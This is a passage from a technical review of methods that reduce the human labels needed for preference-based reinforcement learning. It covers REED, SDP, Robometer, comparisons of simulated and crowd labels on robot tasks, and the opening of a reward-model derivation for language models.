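The predictor in step 3 is deliberately simple, so $z$ has to encode the effects of actions in a form the reward model can use. REED repeats steps 1 to 4 before every batch of labels. The first round runs before the teacher has labelled anything, and later rounds keep $z$ up to date as the policy's behaviour changes. If policy training takes 500,000 steps, 50 labels cover at most 5,000 of them, while the prediction stage can use all 500,000.

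Metcalf and colleagues tried two objectives for step 4. Write $\hat y$ for the predicted encoding of the next state and $y$ for the actual one, which training treats as fixed. The distillation objective is

$$L_{\text{distil}}=-\cos(\hat y,y)$$

The cosine is 1 when the two encodings point in the same direction. Unfortunately, an encoder that gives every state the same encoding also achieves a perfect score, and it has learned nothing. This happened often on the robot-arm tasks of Meta-World, where one observation looks much like the next: the average cosine between stored observations was already 0.9. The contrastive objective guards against it:

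$$L_{\text{contrast}}=-\log\frac{\exp(\cos(\hat y,y)/\tau)}{\sum_k\exp(\cos(\hat y_k,y)/\tau)}$$

Here the $\hat y_k$ are predictions for other transitions in the same batch, so the loss is low only if the right prediction matches $y$ better than they do. It therefore stays high if all states have the same encoding. With $\tau=0.005$, as in the experiments, a cosine that is higher by 0.01 counts $e^{2}\approx7.4$ times as much.

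### Checking the tenfold saving

The main result is that REED performs as well with 50 labels as existing methods do with 500 on three simulated locomotion tasks. The table compares the contrastive version of REED with PEBBLE, the method it builds on. Scores are relative to training on the true reward, as in *B-Pref*, and are averaged over the whole of training and over ten runs. A simulated teacher gave all the labels.

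| Task | PEBBLE, 50 labels | PEBBLE, 200 | PEBBLE, 500 | REED, 50 labels | REED, 200 | REED, 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quadruped Walk | 0.38 | 0.54 | 0.56 | 0.83 | 0.95 | 1.10 |
| Walker Walk | 0.21 | 0.52 | 0.74 | 0.62 | 0.84 | 0.90 |
| Cheetah Run | 0.35 | 0.71 | 0.86 | 0.70 | 0.73 | 0.94 |

On Quadruped Walk, REED with 50 labels beats PEBBLE with 500. The paper's abstract and appendix give REED's score as 0.83, but its main table gives 0.31 and assigns the 0.83 to a rival method. The conclusion holds either way, because REED's distillation version scored 0.65, which is also higher than PEBBLE's score with 500 labels.

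On Walker Walk the saving is smaller. The better version of REED scored 0.66 with 50 labels. PEBBLE scored 0.59 with 250 and 0.74 with 500, so it would need about 370 to match REED, roughly seven times as many. On Cheetah Run, REED with 50 labels did about as well as PEBBLE with 200, four times as many. The advantage there also shrinks at higher scores, and REED would need nearly 400 labels to reach the 0.86 that PEBBLE reached with 500.

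Results differ on the robot arm. On Button Press, REED scored 0.49 with 2,500 labels against PEBBLE's 0.37, but with 10,000 labels the two were level. Much of the gain may come from the reward network REED needs, which encodes the state and the action separately, rather than from predicting states. Without the prediction stage, that network scored 0.58 on Button Press with 2,500 labels, higher than full REED. It did at least as well as full REED in seven of eight comparisons, which covered two arm tasks at four label budgets each. Metcalf and colleagues conclude that the change of network makes no meaningful difference, which is true of the two walking tasks they tested but not of the arm tasks.

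When policies saw camera images instead of exact joint positions, REED with 50 labels beat PEBBLE with 500 on all three locomotion tasks, though both scored close to zero on Cheetah Run. To check whether any extra training task would have the same effect, the researchers trained the encoder to recognise an image and a slightly altered copy as the same scene, which teaches it nothing about actions. On Walker Walk with 50 labels, this image-matching method scored 0.06, the same as PEBBLE, while REED scored up to 0.28. With 1,000 labels, image matching scored 0.46 against PEBBLE's 0.11, so knowledge of what actions do seems to matter most when labels are scarce.

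REED's extra training doesn't teach the reward model which behaviour is good, so fine-tuning has no mistaken preferences to correct. This also limits how far it can reduce the need for labels, because the model must still learn what the teacher wants entirely from them.

### Labelling random behaviour as worthless

Muslimani and Taylor's method, Sub-optimal Data Pre-training (SDP), does give the reward model an opinion before the first label: random behaviour is bad. It has five steps:

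1. Let a policy act at random for 50,000 transitions and record the states and actions.
2. Label every transition with the lowest reward the task can give, which was zero in these experiments.
3. Train the reward model by regression, minimising the average of $(\hat r(s,a)-r_{\min})^2$.
4. Copy the labelled transitions into the policy's stored experience, then let the policy act and learn for another 5,000 to 20,000 steps, depending on the task.
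5. Ask the teacher to compare segments of this new behaviour, and continue with ordinary preference learning.

Step 4 keeps the teacher from using the first labels on random movement, which the model already scores low. Muslimani and Taylor confirmed on a door-opening task that the policy reached different states after this step.

A small example shows what a reward model can and cannot learn from the zeros. The model scores a legged robot as $\hat r=uf+vh$, where $f$ is how wildly the robot thrashes its legs and $h$ is its body's height above the floor. The weights start at random values, $u=0.5$ and $v=0.2$. In the random data the robot always lies on the floor, so $h=0$, while $f$ varies between 1 and 3. With one-step segments, the untrained model scores the mildest thrashing at 0.5 and the wildest at 1.5.

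Regression to zero pushes $u$ to 0 but doesn't change $v$, because $h$ is zero in every example. Both random segments now score 0, so the Bradley–Terry formula gives each a 0.5 chance of being the better one. If one is slightly better, the model still scores them equally, and more random data with the same label would not change that. The model also hasn't learned to reward getting up, since $v$ still has its random starting value.

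Now the policy produces new behaviour. The teacher compares two clips with equal thrashing, $f=1$, and prefers the one with $h=1$ to the one with $h=0.5$. Suppose training on this label raises $v$ to 1. It doesn't affect $u$, because the thrashing cancels out. The pre-trained model then scores the better clip at 1 and the wildest thrashing on the floor at 0, so it gives the better clip a 0.73 probability of being preferred. Without pre-training, the same label leaves the better clip and the wildest thrashing tied at 1.5, and the teacher would need another label to separate them. Pre-training on the zeros makes that extra label unnecessary, but only once there is new behaviour to contrast with the old.

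Learning the zeros from real transitions also matters. Setting every weight in the network to zero produces the same output without training, but it led to much worse policies on Walker Walk, as did pre-training on 50,000 inputs of random numbers.

### Gains in 23 of 36 comparisons

The main experiments added SDP to four preference-learning algorithms (PEBBLE, SURF, RUNE and MRN) on nine tasks. RUNE encourages the policy to explore where several reward models disagree, and MRN adjusts the reward model partly according to how well the policy's value estimates predict the labels. SDP significantly improved either final performance or the average over training in 23 of the 36 combinations, and did not significantly harm either measure in any combination. The table shows the results with PEBBLE, as total reward for the first four tasks and success rates in per cent for the rest.

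| Task | Simulated labels | PEBBLE | PEBBLE with SDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cartpole Swingup | 48 | 226 | 534 |
| Walker Walk | 100 | 174 | 490 |
| Cheetah Run | 200 | 583 | 705 |
| Quadruped Walk | 500 | 350 | 753 |
| Hammer | 7,500 | 10 | 66 |
| Door Unlock | 500 | 42 | 80 |
| Door Lock | 500 | 38 | 80 |
| Drawer Open | 1,000 | 4 | 36 |
| Window Open | 200 | 34 | 54 |

All four algorithms improved significantly on Cartpole Swingup, Walker Walk and Hammer, but only one did on each of Cheetah Run, Door Lock and Window Open. Final performance fell in three combinations of algorithm and task, including a drop from 62 to 40 per cent for RUNE on Door Lock. None of these losses was significant, but each result averages just five runs, which is too few to tell whether such a drop is real.

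To make the comparison fair, the researchers gave the same random data to the algorithms without SDP. The paper's description suggests that these transitions also went into the pool from which the teacher's pairs came. If so, some of the labels in these runs compared one random movement with another, and part of SDP's advantage may come from step 4, which keeps such pairs away from the teacher.

Tests of the separate phases support the same conclusion. On Walker Walk, where the teacher gave numerical ratings instead of comparisons, pre-training the reward model alone and updating the policy alone both did worse than the full method. Adding the zero-labelled data to the policy's experience and then running PEBBLE, without pre-training the reward model, gave roughly a quarter of SDP's final performance. More random data helped up to a point, with the worst results at 5,000 transitions and similar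 or better results at 15,000 and 50,000.

With ratings, SDP reached a final reward of 931 on Walker Walk, compared with 363 for PEBBLE adapted to ratings. On the three tasks tested with ratings, SDP performed nearly as well as policies trained on the true reward, in one case with only 60 ratings. Ratings suit SDP because they fix a zero point, as its pseudo-labels do.

These experiments gave each method the same number of labels, so none of them gives a figure comparable to REED's tenfold reduction in labels. On Walker Walk, SDP stayed ahead with 60, 100 and 200 labels, but the researchers did not measure how many labels the other methods would need to match it.

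### Poor data from a related task

Muslimani and Taylor tested whether poor recordings of one task could help teach the same robot a different task. They tried three pairs: standing data for a walking task, walking data for a running task with a four-legged robot, and drawer-opening data for opening a door. The data came from policies that had trained briefly and scored about 15 to 20 per cent of what a fully trained policy would. They didn't use random movement because a robot moving at random does the same thing whatever the task, so it would not have tested transfer.

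SDP did about as well with this old data as with random data from the new task. It requires only that none of the old behaviour is any good for the new task, while Hejna and Sadigh's method requires labels showing which of two old segments was better.

### Sixteen people, and 40 or 48 labels each

Muslimani and Taylor surveyed 45 studies of preference learning and found that fewer than half had tested their methods on people other than the authors. They recruited 16 participants. Seven used 40 labels to train a pendulum to swing up and balance, and twelve used 48 labels to train a cart to swing up and balance a pole. Three people did both tasks. For each task, participants labelled pairs of roughly two-second clips for one run of SDP and one of PEBBLE, in a session of 60 to 90 minutes.

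SDP was significantly better than PEBBLE on both tasks, in either final performance or the average over training. On the cart task, it also did about as well with people as with a simulated teacher. Policies trained by participants with a background in computing averaged a final reward of 614, and those trained by other participants averaged 649, compared with 534 in the simulated experiments. This is some of the better evidence in the field that a reduction in feedback found with simulated labels also holds with human ones.

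However, the researchers chose these tasks because they are easy enough to solve with a few dozen labels. They also gave participants detailed advice on how to judge, such as that a pole spinning in full circles is usually worse than one that barely moves. Twelve of the 16 participants worked in or studied AI. The researchers found no significant differences by gender, age, education or background, and take this as a sign that the method suits a wide range of users, but the groups were far too small to support that conclusion. On the pendulum, participants without a computing background averaged a reward of 328 and those with one averaged 642, yet even this difference was not statistically significant.

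### Good steps in bad data

SDP assumes that the reward is close to the minimum at every step of the poor data. This largely holds for random movement on the locomotion tasks, where the researchers checked that the true reward was nearly always close to zero. It often doesn't hold for failed attempts at a task. If a robot arm reaches for a cup, grips it, lifts it and then drops it, SDP would label the reach, grip and lift as worthless, even though the arm did most of the job correctly.

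To test how much this matters, Muslimani and Taylor ran SDP on recordings of a fully trained policy on Cheetah Run, with every step labelled zero, and the method failed. In the earlier example, this would be like labelling a standing robot zero. That pushes the weight on height towards zero and leaves behaviour absent from the data, such as toppling over, with whatever score it started with. Later labels can correct this, but a budget of 200 leaves few for that.

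The algorithms in these experiments rescore stored experience as PEBBLE does, gradually replacing the zero rewards with better estimates. This correction matters even when the data are poor, as the policy did worse on Walker Walk when the researchers kept the zeros fixed.

The experiments did not cover policies between one that scores 20 per cent and one that is fully trained, though these produce most of the data a working robot laboratory records. A developer with recordings of near misses would have to cut out the good parts first, or use a method that doesn't judge each step.

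### Ranking whole runs instead of single steps

A failed run can contain many good steps and still be worse than a successful one. *ROBOMETER* (Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) builds a general reward model for robots on comparisons between such runs. Given a written instruction and a video, the model estimates how far the task has progressed at each frame. It starts from a 4-billion-parameter language model that can already interpret video.

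The training set contains 1,059,370 trajectories from 21 types of robot, along with videos of people working in kitchens. Each clip with its own description counts as one trajectory, so 34,098 long recordings from one two-armed robot became 216,911 entries. About 140,000 trajectories come from collections that include failures, and nearly three quarters of these trajectories are from simulators.

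For an expert demonstration, progress labels are easy to compute. Frame $t$ of $T$ gets the label $t/T$, so a frame halfway through gets 0.5. Operators often let the recording run on after the robot has finished, so Liang and colleagues watched ten clips from each source to decide where the task really ended. The rule fails for an unsuccessful run, where progress may rise, fall and rise again. For these the researchers made comparisons, in three ways:

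- **Success against failure.** The program pairs two runs with the same instruction and marks the successful one as better. If both have partial scores, the higher score wins.
- **Right task against wrong task.** It pairs runs of two different tasks, picks one of the two instructions, and marks the run that follows it as better. The other run gets a progress label of zero, however skilful it is.
- **Forward against rewound.** It takes a successful run and plays part of it backwards. A clip in which a robot puts a cup on a shelf beats one in which the robot puts it there and then appears to take it off again. The rewound frames get falling progress labels.

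The model receives eight frames of each video, so it can't use length as a clue. It processes both videos together and outputs its choice separately from its progress estimates, whereas the reward models described so far choose by adding up each video's rewards. The policy later trains on the progress estimates, which the comparisons affect only through the parts of the network that both outputs share. This design worked much better than a version with the Bradley–Terry loss, probably because the model can compare the videos directly.

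### What the failed runs add

Liang and colleagues used Kendall's τ to measure how well the final progress estimates rank failed, mediocre and successful runs of the same task. Kendall's τ is the share of pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order, so it is 1 for a perfect ranking and around 0 for guessing. One test used simulated tasks that were not in the training data, and the other used recordings from real scenes that were new to the model.

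| Training data | New simulated tasks | New real scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Progress labels only | 0.63 | 0.31 |
| Comparisons added, no failed runs | 0.74 | 0.54 |
| Failed runs added | 0.92 | 0.64 |

If there are no ties, the three figures for real scenes mean that the model ordered 66, 77 and 82 per cent of pairs correctly. In those scenes, failed runs also widened the average gap in final score between success and failure from 0.24 to 0.32.

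In simulation, failed runs brought the largest gains in ranking, as Liang and colleagues say, but in real scenes, comparisons made by rewinding videos and swapping instructions, which need no failed runs, added more than twice as much as failed runs did. The simulated result also overstates the value of failed runs. The researchers made the failures for both training and testing by replaying demonstrations with random noise in the actions, so the model had already seen the kind of mistake it had to recognise.

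Rewinding successful videos was the most valuable of the three sources. Without it, the score in real scenes fell from 0.64 to 0.48, compared with 0.56 without the wrong-task pairs and 0.59 without pairs that included poor runs. This simple technique can therefore replace much of the real failure data, presumably because dropping an object or pushing it away looks rather like the end of the task played backwards. It can't imitate failures that look nothing like a reversed success, such as a robot never starting the task or breaking the cup.

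Better rankings also led to faster learning in the two simulated tasks where the researchers tested this. Policies trained with the version whose training data included failed runs needed a quarter to half as many steps as policies rewarded only on success.

### Robots and scenes outside the training data

To test Robometer in real scenes, three universities recorded new runs with human hands and five types of robot. Three of these six were absent from Robometer's training data. The paper gives the size of this test set as 976 runs in one passage and 571 in another. Robometer scored 0.64 overall, compared with 0.50 for the best earlier model, RoboReward, which grades a run from 1 to 5. When the researchers trained Robometer on RoboReward's data instead of their own, it scored 0.55, so the larger dataset accounts for more of the improvement than the training method does.

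Robometer did not clearly do worse on unfamiliar robots than on familiar ones. On two robots missing from its training data, it scored 0.87 (the SO-101, a small arm) and 0.57 (a two-armed Trossen robot). On the Franka arm, which appears throughout the training data, it scored 0.63 in one laboratory and 0.57 in another. The scores can't support a finer comparison because the tasks differed between these sets and some sets had only a few dozen runs.

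Robometer was much better at telling tasks apart than at judging quality. When it compared two videos directly, it picked the run that followed the instruction 97.6 per cent of the time. When both runs attempted the right task, it picked the better one 82.5 per cent of the time, ranging from 75 to 90 per cent across the six sets. A general language model that compared only the last frames scored 55.5 per cent, little better than guessing.

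The researchers then used the scores to train policies on real robots. One robot arm initially succeeded in 20 per cent of attempts to take a bowl out of a dish rack and put it on the table. After about 40 minutes of practice with Robometer, during which a person stepped in only to reset the scene, it succeeded in 85 per cent. With RoboReward it reached 55 per cent, partly because that model often gave the top score when the robot picked up the wrong object. On a two-stage task, placing corn in a pot and then putting on the lid, success rose from 20 to 70 per cent with Robometer but did not rise with RoboReward. Each success rate was measured over 20 attempts.

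The model still misses some failures. It has no contact-force data, so it can't detect a weak grip until the object slips, and with only eight frames it may miss a brief but important event in a long task.

### Training without later human labels

Liang and colleagues collected no human preference labels after pre-training, and trained policies directly on Robometer's scores. People contributed to the pre-training data by steering robots through demonstrations and by giving partial scores to about 12,000 runs in an existing collection called RoboArena, but nobody compared runs for the tasks used to test the model. The experiments therefore can't show how many labels pre-training would save, or whether a few labels would correct the model's mistakes.

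The closest thing to a fine-tuning test used RoboFAC, a set of 11,000 successful and failed runs. Robometer's ranking score on RoboFAC rose from 0.44 to 0.80 after fine-tuning, while the language model Robometer was built from reached only 0.10 after fine-tuning on the same data. Pre-training evidently helped, but the gap is hard to interpret because the same language model reached 0.92 on new simulated tasks after training on about 3,600 runs. The labels again recorded success and failure, not human preferences.

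Most of the comparisons in Robometer's million-trajectory dataset concern whether the robot did the task. They rarely involve two successful runs, such as one in which the robot sets a glass down gently and one in which it bangs it down on the table. A household that cares about the difference would have to supply its own labels to teach it to the model.

Luu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Video-Based Optimal Transport for Feedback-Efficient Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, start with human labels on a handful of runs and a large store of unlabelled runs from the same task. A ready-made video model turns each run into a series of numerical descriptions. Optimal transport, a technique for matching two collections with the smallest total mismatch, then aligns the unlabelled runs with the labelled ones to give them pseudo-labels. With few human labels, the method beat earlier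 ones that learn from fixed recordings, and it also produced usable rewards on real robots. Unlike zero rewards assigned to random movement, the pseudo-labels can reflect a preference for gentle handling if the human labels do.

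## Simulated labels compared with people's, 2024

Simulated teachers supplied nearly all the labels behind the savings reported for robots, so those figures hold for human teachers only if simulated and human labels have similar effects. Some researchers have tried to make simulated teachers more like people by adding errors. Others have had people and a program label the same behaviour, then compared the resulting policies.

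### Adding errors to a simulated teacher

Lee and colleagues built the five errors in *B-Pref* into one short program. Given segments A and B, it works as follows:

1. If both total rewards fall below a threshold, discard the pair.
2. If the totals differ by less than a threshold, record a tie.
3. Otherwise choose A with the probability given below, and B if not.
4. Reverse the choice with probability $\epsilon$.

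$$P(A\succ B)=\frac{\exp\big(\beta\sum_t\gamma^{H-t}r(s_t^A,a_t^A)\big)}{\exp\big(\beta\sum_t\gamma^{H-t}r(s_t^A,a_t^A)\big)+\exp\big(\beta\sum_t\gamma^{H-t}r(s_t^B,a_t^B)\big)}$$

This is the Bradley–Terry formula with two additions. The constant $\beta$ sets how reliable the teacher is. The teacher chooses at random when $\beta$ is zero and always picks the segment with the higher total when $\beta$ is very large. In a segment of $H$ steps, a $\gamma$ below 1 makes the teacher short-sighted by giving later steps more weight. In the experiments, each threshold was a tenth of the current policy's average reward over a segment of that length, so both thresholds rose as the policy improved.

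In the first example of a simulated teacher, segment A earns 1.0, 0.2 and 0.2 (total 1.4) and segment B earns 0.2, 0.4 and 0.7 (total 1.3). If the policy currently averages 0.5 per step, it earns 1.5 over three steps, and the thresholds are 0.15.

| Teacher | Calculation | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Ideal | 1.4 is more than 1.3 | A |
| Noisy, $\beta=1$ | A gap of 0.1 gives a probability of 0.52 | A slightly more often than B |
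| Short-sighted, $\gamma=0.9$ | Weighted totals are 1.19 and 1.22 | B |
| Mistaken, $\epsilon=0.1$ | One label in ten is wrong | A nine times in ten |
| Skipping | Both totals exceed 0.15 | A |
| Ties | The gap of 0.1 is below 0.15 | Tie |

Noise and mistakes have similar effects on this pair but different effects on easier ones. If the totals were 5 apart, the noisy teacher would choose wrongly less than 1 per cent of the time, and the mistaken one still 10 per cent.

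Lee and colleagues tested the errors one at a time. On a hard task, in which a four-legged robot learns to walk, the teachers that skipped pairs or declared ties led to better policies than the ideal teacher. For ties, a likely reason is that the ideal teacher has to pick a winner even when the totals are 1.31 and 1.30. The loss ignores the margin, so the reward model learns to separate these two clips as firmly as it would separate a walk from a fall, whereas a tie trains it to score them alike.

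Researchers still use these rules. *To Go Far, Go Together* (2026) applies all five errors in sequence to every pair, and *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* (2026) adapts them to teachers who judge one segment at a time. But all these teachers start from the benchmark's reward and then distort it or withhold an answer, so none represents a real person who might want something different from what the benchmark's designers wanted.

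### Fifty people per pair

In *Can You Rely on Synthetic Labellers in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning?*, Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues (2024) compared labels from an ideal simulated teacher with labels from a large crowd of people. They used each set of labels to train policies for a simulated two-legged walker on three tasks, standing, walking and running. For both sets they used REED, their earlier method for training a reward model to capture the effects of actions.

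All the policies shared their first 10,000 steps, made up of random movement followed by a search for novel states. Each policy then received 1,000 labels in ten rounds of 100 labelled pairs, one round every 20,000 steps. After the last round, at step 190,000, each policy trained for another 310,000 steps with no new labels.

In each round the researchers sent 200 pairs to the crowd, and 50 people judged each pair. People could choose either clip, call the two equally good, or say they could not tell. The most common answer became the label. The researchers dropped the pairs labelled "cannot tell", at most 27 in any round, and drew 100 pairs from the rest. Altogether, 2,033 people in 46 countries made about 280,000 judgements.

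Most projects could not use a procedure nearly this careful. At the pace of the 2017 contractors, one person could supply 1,000 labels in about an hour, but collecting 50 votes on each of 2,000 pairs would take about 100 hours. Voting also removes most individual mistakes, so any remaining difference from the simulated teacher reflects what the crowd tends to see or want.

### Better at first, worse at the end

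The policies began identically, so the first round used the same clips for all three tasks, whether people or the program labeled them. The researchers trained a reward model on each set of labels, then used each reward model to train a policy for 20,000 steps. This first round is the cleanest comparison in the study because afterward the policies trained from human labels and those trained from the program's labels behaved differently and so produced different clips.

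The table gives returns normalised relative to a policy trained on the true reward for the same number of steps. The last two columns come from the full training runs.

| Task | Labels | After the first round | Average up to the last round | Average after the last round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stand | People | 0.66 | 0.59 | 0.61 |
| Stand | Simulated | 0.54 | 0.60 | 0.96 |
| Walk | People | 0.87 | 0.56 | 0.80 |
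| Walk | Simulated | 0.69 | 0.54 | 0.91 |
| Run | People | 1.01 | 0.40 | 0.53 |
| Run | Simulated | 0.96 | 0.42 | 0.60 |

People's labels did better than simulated ones in the first round on every task. The advantage is small in practice, because even a policy trained on the true reward has barely started learning after so few steps. The score of 1.01 at running means matching a policy that still runs badly. Over the first 190,000 steps of the full runs, the two kinds of labels did equally well.

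After the last round, simulated labels were ahead on all three tasks, by 0.35 for standing, 0.11 for walking and 0.07 for running. The standard deviations were 0.03 to 0.05, so the first two gaps are unlikely to be due to chance. Christiano and colleagues had also found human labels somewhat less effective on most tasks, but they reported results for whole runs and did not examine when people fell behind.

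The gap appeared when the labels stopped, which suggests that the reward model learned from people contained errors that further feedback had been limiting. Ibarz and colleagues saw something similar on Atari when they froze a reward model and trained a new policy on it. Here both reward models were frozen, so freezing alone can't explain the gap, but it could have exposed weaknesses that were greater in one of them.

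The scoring also favours the simulated teacher. The same formula produced its labels and graded the final policies, so policies trained on the crowd's labels score lower wherever people judge good standing differently from the formula. The formula is also only a rough measure of the task. One policy that learned to walk from people's labels was running, with both feet off the ground at once, yet policies of this kind averaged 0.80 on the walking score.

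### Agreement and performance came apart

In the first round, the crowd's label matched the simulated one on 71 per cent of pairs for standing, 75 per cent for walking and 58 per cent for running. The difference in performance was largest for walking, at 0.18, and smallest for running, at 0.05, although one might expect it to be largest where agreement was lowest.

Part of the reason is that the simulated teacher never declared a tie, while the crowd often did. If, out of 100 pairs, people agreed with the simulated teacher on 58, called 25 a tie and chose the other clip in 17, the labels would match on only 58 per cent of pairs, but people would have agreed with the teacher on 77 per cent of the pairs where they expressed a preference. The ties mostly do no harm, and Metcalf and colleagues think they explain the crowd's early lead. In the first round nearly every clip shows a robot thrashing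 about, and the simulated teacher picks a winner each time, however trivial the difference. Lee and colleagues' result with ties on the four-legged robot supports this explanation.

The agreement rate also counts every pair equally, though some pairs matter much more than others. Wrongly labeling one kind of thrashing as better than another does little harm to a policy as long as the reward model learns that standing up is better than lying down. A few consistent errors about good posture can do more damage, and may hardly change the agreement rate.

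Agreement among the people was no better a guide to how well their policies would perform. Metcalf and colleagues measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 when people agree no more than they would by chance and 1 when they always agree. It rose from about 0.1 in the first round to 0.45 in the last, so people agreed most shortly before the policies based on their labels fell behind.

The researchers also tried training only on the 100 first-round pairs on which people agreed most. Compared with choosing pairs at random, this lowered the score from 0.66 to 0.55 for standing and from 0.87 to 0.56 for walking, but raised it slightly for running, from 1.01 to 1.08. Training on the pairs with the least agreement was worse than random on all three tasks. Pairs that everyone judges alike are probably the obvious ones, so training only on those teaches the reward model little about closer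 cases.

### When both behaviours are nearly right

Metcalf and colleagues conclude that people become less able to guide a policy as it approaches the target behaviour. Suppose two clips of 50 steps show good walking, one earning 0.96 per step and the other 0.94. The totals are 48 and 47, so the program always picks the first, but a person just sees two robots walking well for a second or two. If most people call this a tie, or split evenly, the reward model never learns the difference between 0.94 and 0.96, and a policy trained on it gets no signal to improve further.

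In *CLARIFY*, Mu, Hu and colleagues (2025) showed people pairs of 1.5-second clips whose total rewards differed by 30, 10 or 1 on the walking task, and by 300, 100 or 10 on two robot-arm tasks. As the difference shrank, people skipped more pairs and agreed less often with the benchmark's reward. The labellers were the researchers, and they judged only 20 pairs at each difference in each of three runs. But their instructions followed the parts of the benchmark's reward in order, such as stability first and then speed. Because they were trying to apply the benchmark's standard, their errors are good evidence of a limit on what people can see in a short clip.

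The walker study fits this account less well. For walking and running, ties became rarer, then more common again after step 110,000, as one would expect if good clips are hard to tell apart. For standing, ties kept declining and agreement between people kept rising, yet people's labels ended furthest behind on this task. If people couldn't tell the clips apart, their agreement shouldn't have risen. They may instead have shared a standard for good standing that differed from the formula, or their labels may not have covered the postures that the policy later adopted. The study scored the policies only by the formula, so its results can't separate these possibilities.

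Asking people to compare segments that are easier to tell apart can help to some extent. Mu and colleagues trained a network to place segments far apart if a teacher could easily distinguish them, then used these distances to choose pairs. With 100 human labels on the walking task, policies trained this way reached a return of 421, compared with 266 when the pairs chosen were those on which several reward models disagreed most. People's labels matched the benchmark's reward 87 per cent of the time with the first method and 67 per cent with the second. But always choosing the clearest pairs was worse than sampling a mixture. With a simulated teacher that skipped pairs too close to call, it lowered success from 78 to 61 per cent on turning a dial and from 68 to 49 per cent on sweeping an object into place. This is consistent with the crowd study, where the pairs with the most agreement also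 made poor training data on their own.

### Results that change with the method

Two earlier studies suggest that human labels aren't just a weaker version of simulated ones, so testing a method on a simulated teacher and adjusting the score downward may not predict how well it works with human labels. Both trained policies on fixed recordings, without letting them try anything new, and scored them on a scale where a random policy gets 0 and an expert 100.

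*Preference Transformer* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2023) compared three designs for the reward model. The standard design scores each step separately and adds up the scores. The second takes earlier steps into account when it scores a step. The third, which the paper introduced, also gives some steps more weight than others, since a single stumble may decide a person's choice. The table shows average scores over four sets of recordings of walking and hopping robots.

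| Reward model | Simulated labels | Human labels |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 79.6 | 62.4 |
| With memory of earlier steps | 85.6 | 71.0 |
| Preference Transformer | 80.1 | 83.7 |

A researcher with only the simulated results would choose the second design and see almost no benefit in the third, but with human labels the third is clearly best. The averages make this pattern look more general than it is, because about three quarters of the standard design's fall comes from one set of hopping recordings, where results varied enormously between runs. The researchers also provided the human labels themselves.

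On every task, Kim and colleagues found that people often disagreed with the simulated teacher. In one pair of clips, a four-legged robot in a maze was closer to the goal but lying on its back. The simulated teacher ranked that clip higher, but the person preferred the one in which the robot could still walk. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) describes earlier work which found that people's preferences follow regret, a measure of how far behaviour falls short of the best possible, more closely than the reward collected during the clip. This explains the person's choice, since the overturned robot has probably lost its chance of reaching the goal and so has high regret. A simulated teacher that compared regret would match people more closely in such cases, but calculating regret would require knowing the best course of action from every state.

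*Direct Preference-based Policy Optimization without Reward Modeling* (An, Zuo and colleagues, 2023) reports a difference in the opposite direction. Their method trains a policy, without a reward model, to act more like the preferred segments and less like the rejected ones. They compared it with the Preference Transformer combined with either IQL or CQL, two standard algorithms for learning from recordings. With human labels on walking, running and hopping tasks, their method averaged 78.8, the IQL version 67.8 and the CQL version 62.2. With labels from a simulated teacher, their method and the IQL version did about as well, but the CQL version did much worse.

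The IQL and CQL versions used the same reward model design but trained the policy differently. The effect of the label source therefore depended on the policy training method, which doesn't use the labels directly. An and colleagues don't explain why, and they present the simulated results only as a chart of averages, so the size of the drop is uncertain. They conclude that the two kinds of label "should not be treated interchangeably". Kim's standard reward model did worse with people's labels and the CQL combination did worse with simulated ones, so no single correction would convert one kind of result into the other.

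Some tests with people also make simulated and human labels look more alike than they are. In *Residual Reward Models*, Cao, Rogel-García and colleagues (2025) had five volunteers label 400 pairs of clips for a window-opening task, but showed each clip's total benchmark reward above it as a guide. Volunteers who were unsure could follow the number.

### Implications for pre-training

Metcalf and colleagues compared simulated labels with crowd labels in separate runs. They did not pre-train a reward model on simulated labels and then fine-tune it on crowd labels, so any conclusion about pre-training is an inference.

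The results suggest that simulated labels could supply fine distinctions that people can't see. Pre-training uses simulated labels before people's, although simulated labels did better late in training and people's did better early. But a simulator can label skilled behaviour before anyone has trained a policy for the new task, provided that recordings of such behaviour exist. Hejna and Sadigh had these recordings because scripted policies could already do the earlier tasks. Muslimani and Taylor's random movements contain no skilled behaviour, so pre-training on them cannot teach the difference between a good walk and a slightly better one.

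Fine-tuning could then erase these distinctions. Suppose the pre-trained model scores one good walk 1 point above another, giving the first a 0.73 probability of being preferred, but a person sees no difference. If the developer records a tie, the loss pulls the gap towards zero with a strength of $0.73-0.5=0.23$, almost as strong as the 0.27 with which a label confirming the model's choice would widen it. If the developer discards the pair, the gap stays the same. It would make sense to let people answer either "cannot tell" or "equally good", as the crowd study did, and to train only on the "equally good" answers.

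Keeping a fine distinction is useful only if people would care about it. The simulated labels encode the simulator's reward, including its designers' mistakes. A model that has learned from them to separate a walk scored 0.94 from one scored 0.96 may be separating two walks that the robot's owner finds equally good, or preferring the one the owner would like less. An experiment that combined simulated and human labels would also need people to judge the final policies, because the benchmark's score would count every correction people made to its reward as an error.

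## Comparisons built from model outputs and raw text, 2025 and 2026

Simulated labels depend on a reward formula, and nobody has one for a good essay or a clear explanation, so language model researchers have looked for comparisons that need no reward. In 2025 and 2026 they built them from records of which language model wrote an answer and which passage follows another on a web page. A program can record both without human labelling, but neither establishes which text is better, so the reward model still has to learn that from another source.

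### From a reward formula to telling policies apart

*Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models*, by Shihan Dou and colleagues, introduces a method called POLAR, short for policy discriminative learning. It starts from a formula that links a reward to the policy it produces. Developers usually train a language model to raise its reward, with a penalty for drifting away from the policy it started as. Write $\pi_{\text{init}}(\tau|x)$ for the probability that the initial policy gives answer $\tau$ to prompt $x$, and $\beta$ for the strength of the penalty. The best policy under this objective is

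$$\pi^*(\tau|x)=\frac{\pi_{\text{init}}(\tau|x)\;e^{\,r(x,\tau)/\beta}}{Z(x)}$$

where $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities for each prompt add up to 1. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives the reward:

$$r(x,\tau)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(\tau|x)}{\pi_{\text{init}}(\tau|x)}+\beta\log Z(x)$$

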